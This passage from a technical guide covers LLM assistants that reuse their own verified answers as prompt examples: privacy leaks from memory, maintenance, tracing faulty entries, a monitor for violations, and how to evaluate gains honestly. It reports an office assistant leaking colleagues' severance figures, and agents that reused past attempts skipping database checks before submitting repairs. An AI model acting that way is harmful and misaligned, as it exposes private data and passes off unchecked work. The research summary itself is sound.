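A growing pool can also expose private information. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave office assistants the same requests with memories of different sizes, and counted only violations that occurred with memory but not without it. The rate of these violations tended to rise as memory grew. One assistant had a summary of two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, and told a third employee to expect £20,000. A stored query that contains a customer's name could cause a similar leak at the shop. The engineer should remove such details before storing a query, even if its SQL is correct.

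### A maintenance routine

Most of the maintenance can be a short weekly review. The engineer could start with these signs:

| Sign | Possible cause | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| More answers pass, but spot checks find more errors | Copies of a mistake that the verifier misses | The examples shown for the wrong answers |
| One entry appears in a large share of prompts | The pool has little variety | That entry, by hand |
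| Answers match an example too closely | The model is copying details that should change | Names, dates and conditions |
| Failures start on a particular date | The database, tools or rules changed | Entries last checked before that date |
| Answers without examples do better | Stale entries or a poor route | The most used entries for those queries |

A system can also check retrieved entries for problems before it answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved entries, and considers the entries' age and similarity. It caught 97.0% and 98.4% of the violations in two tests. These figures don't account for false alarms, so an operator should measure those before letting a monitor block entries. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system can drop the suspicious entry, answer without examples or ask a person.

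Since there won't be time to re-check every entry, it is reasonable to rank them by their estimated chance of being wrong multiplied by how often the system uses them. An entry with a 10% chance of being wrong and 40 uses a month ranks above one with a 50% chance and two uses. Entries that passed only a weak check, or passed after many attempts, should start with a higher estimate. It also makes sense to check most of the first 50 entries by hand and fewer later, because early corrections worked best in the experiments on factual records.

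When a bad entry turns up, deleting it leaves its copies in place. Wang and colleagues make this point about trajectories produced under a faulty rule, from which the same rule can return in a new lesson. The fields recording which examples and lessons the model saw make it possible to find them:

```
suspects = {bad entry}
repeat until no new entries turn up:
    add every entry whose prompt included a suspect
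remove all suspects from the active pool

for each suspect except the bad entry, oldest first:
    re-check it, using a test that catches the known fault
    if it passes: put it back
    otherwise: answer its query again without any suspects
               and store the new answer only if it passes
delete the bad entry, but keep its record in the archive
```

Re-checking the answers on the list is better than deleting them all, because most are correct. In the first calculation above, 14% of the accepted answers that followed a wrong example are wrong, compared with 3% of those that followed a correct one. Tracing finds errors about five times as often as checking at random. The new test has to differ from the one that missed the fault. For the missing DISTINCT, the engineer would use the small database in which one customer ordered twice.

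*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) automates part of this. Its method follows the links from a faulty memory to the memories derived from it. It sets aside a derived memory if that memory has no other support and still contains a telltale number, date, identifier or status from the faulty one. It then repeats the steps that depended on the fault. This works well for a wrong price but would miss the shop's error, because that error is a missing word, DISTINCT. The engineer should also search the pool for any query that joins customers to orders and counts rows without DISTINCT, since the model may have made the same mistake without copying it.

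Wrong entries can also cause damage outside the pool. An analyst may have put the wrong Japanese figure in a report, so the assistant's log should link each answer to the entries used to produce it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, recommends such a link for every action. Only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back changes, and none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. An operator should therefore test the procedure by planting a known error in a copy of the pool and counting how many of its descendants the search finds.

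The last step is to fix the verifier, which would otherwise accept the same mistake again. In the shop's case, the assistant should run every new query on the small test database before storing it.

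## Testing whether the reuse helped

To find out whether the examples helped, the engineer has to compare the shop assistant's answers with and without them, using the same questions, model and instructions. If the assistant simply answers more questions correctly in June than in May, the pool may not be the reason, because the analysts may have asked easier questions or the engineer may have improved the instructions.

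### A frozen pool and held-out tasks

The cleaner of two procedures scores tasks that never contribute to the pool:

1. Set the held-out tasks aside before the pool gets its first entry. Keep a second, smaller group for choosing settings, such as the number of examples.
2. Remove near-duplicates of the held-out tasks from the tasks that will fill the pool.
3. Fill the pool in a random order, using the verifier that the real system will have.
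4. Freeze the pool, so that nothing enters or leaves it during scoring.
5. Attempt every held-out task with and without examples. Record whether each answer is right and everything it cost.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new orders and random seeds. Rescoring a single pool would miss the differences between pools.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives an example of the first step. Before any run, the researchers assigned 16 tasks for learning, 12 for screening the results and 86 for the final test. Every memory that reached the final test raised success there by 9 to 17 points.

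In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) had no separate tasks for choosing a setting, because they had used those tasks to collect lessons. They compared settings directly on the test tasks, which favours whichever setting was luckiest. To offset this, they also reported results for showing the model every lesson, a rule fixed in advance. For gpt-oss-120b, the best setting gained 15.5 points and the fixed rule gained 11.3.

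Removing near-duplicates takes some judgement. "How many Norwegian customers bought something in March?" is a near-duplicate of the stored question about Norway, because the assistant can copy the whole answer. The question about Japan doesn't count as one, because the pool is meant to help with questions like it. The engineer could run the SQL from the stored entries most similar to a held-out question and look closely at any that return the right answer. If analysts often repeat questions, she can score the repeats separately.

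Testing frozen copies of the pool at several sizes also shows how the benefit grows with the pool. *MetaExp* (2026) describes such a protocol, which starts with an empty pool and tests each frozen copy on the same separate set of tasks.

### Scoring a stream of queries

An assistant that keeps learning in use can be tested on its incoming queries, as long as each score comes before the feedback:

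```
for each query x in the stream:
    answer x with the current pool and record the score
    only then: get the feedback and update the pool
```

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) used this procedure on 109 tasks from four environments. Their agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and they scored all 16 before any could affect the next prompt. Later attempts at the same task could add experience but didn't count towards the score. They tested every method on the same five random task orders.

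The tasks need to be run in several orders because the results from a single order can mislead. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested ExpRAG, a simple method that retrieves similar past tasks and their outcomes. ExpRAG's average success rate on household and science tasks was 57% when the easy tasks came first and 69% when the hard tasks came first. Shuffling removes the bursts and changes of real use, so it makes sense to add one run in the original order.

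### Telling a gain from noise

Two runs with identical settings can give different results. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of 168 tasks switched between success and failure, although the total number of successes barely changed. If each switch is equally likely to go either way, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √32 = 5.7 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points. By this calculation, a gap between two single runs must be about eleven tasks to be convincing. The researchers treat gaps of under five tasks as noise. Averaging five runs on each side cuts the standard deviation to 2.5 tasks.

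It also helps to keep the result for each task, because the overall success rate doesn't show which tasks changed. *After the Fix* (2026) compares agents with no memory, a flawed memory and a corrected one. In one setting, correcting the memory turned 46 failures into successes, but the agent without memory had already solved 22 of those tasks, so nearly half of the improvement only undid harm from the flawed memory. In another setting, ten tasks improved and ten got worse, so the success rate stayed at 45%.

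### Comparisons that isolate the cause

A gain over no examples doesn't show which part of the loop produced it. Each of these comparisons tests a different explanation:

| Compare the self-made pool with | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| No examples | Whether the examples help at all |
| A fixed labelled set, with as many examples per prompt | Whether the pool beats the usual alternative |
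| A labelled pool of equal size, retrieved in the same way | Whether it matters who wrote the solutions |
| Random entries from the self-made pool | Whether choosing similar entries helps |
| Unchecked self-made answers | Whether the verifier helps |
| Repeated sampling without examples, at equal cost | Whether the computation is better spent on more attempts |

The labelled pool should contain the same queries as the self-made one, so that only the solutions differ. The unchecked pool stores every answer, so it is larger than the checked pool and has a higher share of wrong answers. To separate these effects, the engineer could also test a random sample of the unchecked pool that is the same size as the checked pool.

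Without a comparison to using no examples, a loss can look like a gain. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) gave Minecraft agents different kinds of earlier experience, with five matched seeds. In tasks about making stone tools, the agents' average completion score was 15% with no experience, 5% with related experience and 2.5% with unrelated experience. Comparing only the last two scores would make related experience look useful. In tasks about species of wood, the agents scored 40% both with related experience and with none.

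Mirtaheri and colleagues come close to testing the verifier's contribution. One version of their agent kept its best attempt from each round, even if it had failed, while another kept at most one successful attempt per task. Both stopped adding attempts when the prompt was full. The first version averaged 43.5% success and the second 49.4%. On SQL repair tasks, the first scored 27.9%, slightly below the 28.5% of an agent with no memory, while the second scored 32.7%. But on repairs to a software project, the first version did slightly better than the second.

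The agent without examples also has to be strong, or the comparison can overstate the benefit of reuse. In *Evo-Memory*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ExpRAG succeeded at 63% of interactive tasks, 39 points above the basic baseline but only 6 above a ReAct agent with no stored experience.

A similar problem arises when two memory systems use different agents. Jayaram and colleagues reached 89.3% on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2, while ACE, which keeps a written playbook of lessons, reached 80.4%. But without memory the two agents scored 79.8% and 72.0%, so the gains from memory were 9.5 and 8.4 points.

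### Coverage, accuracy and true answers

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts is right, while accuracy is the share for which the one answer the user receives is right. *ArcMemo* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports both on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 46.3% with one attempt and 55.2% when either of two attempts could count. With a memory of general concepts, it solved 49.3% and 59.3%. The memory therefore added about three points with one attempt and four with two. Comparing 59.3% with 46.3% would wrongly attribute a 13-point gain to the memory.

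The higher scores are legitimate on the benchmark because its rules allow two attempts. An analyst at the shop gets only one answer, so accuracy is the better measure for her.

Researchers need the true answers to score the system, but many also use them to decide what enters the pool. StreamBench, *Evo-Memory* and the study by Mirtaheri and colleagues all give the system correctness signals from the benchmark. Their results therefore show what the loop can achieve with nearly perfect feedback, which a deployed system may not have.

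The engineer could fill one pool of examples using the true answers and another using the real verifier, then measure the model's accuracy with each. If only the first pool helps, she should improve the verifier before changing how the system retrieves examples.

### How a gain can disappear at equal cost

A fair comparison counts all of each method's input and output tokens, checks, failed attempts, and calls that write or select lessons. Counting only output would leave out most of the tokens that examples add. In Jayaram and colleagues' tests, showing DeepSeek-V3.2 all its lessons raised the total from 148,000 to 263,000 tokens per task, almost entirely because the prompts were longer.

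Suppose an output token costs as much as four input tokens. At the shop, an attempt without examples uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, so it costs as much as 4,000 input tokens. Examples add 4,000 tokens to the prompt, which doubles the cost. Without examples, the assistant answers 90% of the easier half of the questions correctly and 30% of the harder half, an average of 60%. With examples, it averages 72%, a gain of 12 percentage points.

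Now let the assistant without examples try again whenever a verifier rejects its first answer. A check costs 1,000 units, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On the hard questions, 28.5% of first answers are correct and accepted. The verifier rejects 64.5%, and 30% of the second attempts are right, which adds 19.4 points. The same calculation for the easy questions gives this table:

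| Method | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no examples | 90% | 30% | 60% | 4,000 |
| One attempt with examples | not split | not split | 72% | 8,000 |
| One check and a possible retry, no examples | 98% | 48% | 73% | 6,560 |

The gain has disappeared, even though the retries use fewer units than the examples. The table also leaves out the units used to fill the pool. If that took 500 attempts, at 5,000 units each including checks, it adds 5,000 units per question when spread over the next 500 questions, but only 50 when spread over the next 50,000.

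A comparison with retries would favour the examples if no verifier were available when the assistant answers. The assistant could also use both, so the engineer should compare the methods at several budgets.

Published comparisons that allow equal resources disagree. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents a series of machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. The agents either kept their earlier work or started afresh on every problem. After a quarter of the time, those that kept their work led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they led by 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Keeping earlier work mostly saved time, which is useful if the agent can stop early.

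*EdgeBench* (2026) found that experience still helped when compared with fresh attempts given the same total time. Claude Opus 4.8 had 12 hours for each of 17 tasks, and one continuous run did better than the best of six fresh two-hour runs. But the experience came from the same task, so this is closer to refining an answer than to reusing answers to other queries.

### Training on the same verified answers

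The same answers can also be used to update the model's weights. *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training* (Moradi, Mudur and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, *VDS-TTT*. The model writes several answers to each test question, and a small separate model scores them. If the best score passes a threshold, usually 0.99, the system trains a small set of add-on weights to make that answer more likely.

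The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500, where it scored 20.8% without any of this.

| Answers sampled per question | Best-scoring answer, no training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 30.6% |
| 8 | 33.6% | 36.6% |
| 16 | 36.8% | 37.2% |

With 16 answers per question, the full method gained 16.4 points. Choosing the best-scoring answer accounts for 16.0 of those points, and training accounts for the other 0.4, which is two questions out of 500. With two answers per question, training accounts for more than half of the gain.

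Moradi and colleagues trained on the test questions, so these scores don't separate improvement on those questions from improvement on new ones. They also ran the method repeatedly and proposed stopping when accuracy levelled off, which a deployed system can't do without the true answers.

They did not test the same answers as examples in the prompt. Mirtaheri and colleagues, however, compared the two uses by letting Qwen3.5-9B learn from its own attempts through the prompt, its weights or both. Average success was 28.8% with neither, 37.0% with reinforcement learning, 49.4% with the best way of keeping past attempts in the prompt, and 51.6% with both. A different training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that sees extra feedback, lowered the average to 27.1%.

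Reusing past attempts also led agents to skip useful checks. On the SQL tasks, they increasingly submitted a repair without first querying the database. Adding reinforcement learning largely restored this step. A test that records only success would miss this change in behavior, which could matter when the database changes and earlier approaches no longer work.

Some methods need more work before any question is answered, and others need more for each query. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) reports that building a memory for AIME problems took 10.5 hours, compared with 19.5 hours for reinforcement learning. But a trained model may need less work per query. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model trained on answers it had checked itself needed one call per problem, whereas sampling and checking when answering could take 168. The trained model also did better in five of six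 comparisons.

### Benchmarks with a stream of related tasks

Newer benchmarks measure whether a system improves over a series of tasks. *Evo-Memory* does this by turning ten existing datasets into streams of tasks. Wei and colleagues found that their more elaborate method, ReMem, gained more on datasets whose tasks were more alike. The correlation between task similarity and gain was 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both correlations are based on only a few datasets, but they fit the idea that a pool of saved answers helps only when similar tasks recur.

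*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduces new tasks with hidden regularities for an agent to discover. In one task, which is close to the shop's problem, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries that it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

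They run each system with and without its history on the same questions and calculate

normalised gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A rise from 40% to 55%, with a maximum of 100%, is a gain of 25% of the possible improvement. Across six kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt had the best result, a gain of 25.4%. ACE gained 8.6% and was the most expensive system, at $62.80 per full run. Agents often failed to correct early mistaken conclusions even when feedback contradicted them.

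*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lists several other benchmarks of this kind. In SkillFlow, for example, agents start with no stored skills and work through families of tasks that share a workflow.

### When conditions change after the experience

A pool can do very well on near-repeats of its tasks and much worse once something changes. *MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 navigation tasks in a simulated warehouse. A robot controlled by a vision-language model had to find items and sometimes return to an earlier place. The robot's memory came from demonstrations by a route planner that had access to the map, not from its own attempts. The stored routes were correct when recorded, so wrong entries can't explain the failures.

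The table gives success rates with one or four demonstrations per task.

| What the prompt included | Original start, one | New start, one | New start, four | New start, four, route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's recent steps only | 15.2% | 22.3% | 22.3% | 10.0% |
| Full demonstrations as well | 95.3% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| A written summary as well | 43.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 17.3% |
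| The excerpt that best matched its view as well | 100.0% | 51.7% | 66.0% | 37.0% |

Testing only from the original start would have overstated the benefit of excerpts, which added 85 points there but 29 from a new start. Summaries were hardly affected by the new start because they described where things were, but their success fell by more than half when a familiar route was blocked. A method may therefore handle one kind of change but not another.

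Tang and colleagues also kept the robot's start fixed and varied where the demonstration began. With excerpts, the robot succeeded 90.0% of the time when the demonstration began nearby and 43.0% when it began far away. Replacing half of the relevant demonstrations with ones from other tasks lowered success for both full demonstrations and excerpts.

The shop's engineer could run a similar test on a copy of the database. She could score familiar questions first, then questions about new countries and dates, then the same questions after replacing the two-letter country codes in the copy with full names. The last score would show how much the pool might reduce the assistant's accuracy after such a change, before anyone updates the pool.

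### A checklist for reading a claimed gain

- What did the same agent score without stored examples?
- Could test answers have reached the pool through near-duplicates, early feedback or settings chosen on the test?
- Did true answers decide what entered the pool, or a verifier that the real system would have?
- Does the score count the one answer a user gets, or any correct attempt?
- Would repeated sampling do as well for the same total cost?
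- Is the gain larger than the difference between identical runs, and does it hold in several task orders?
- Do random or unchecked examples give most of the same benefit?
- Which tasks got worse, and what happens when conditions change?
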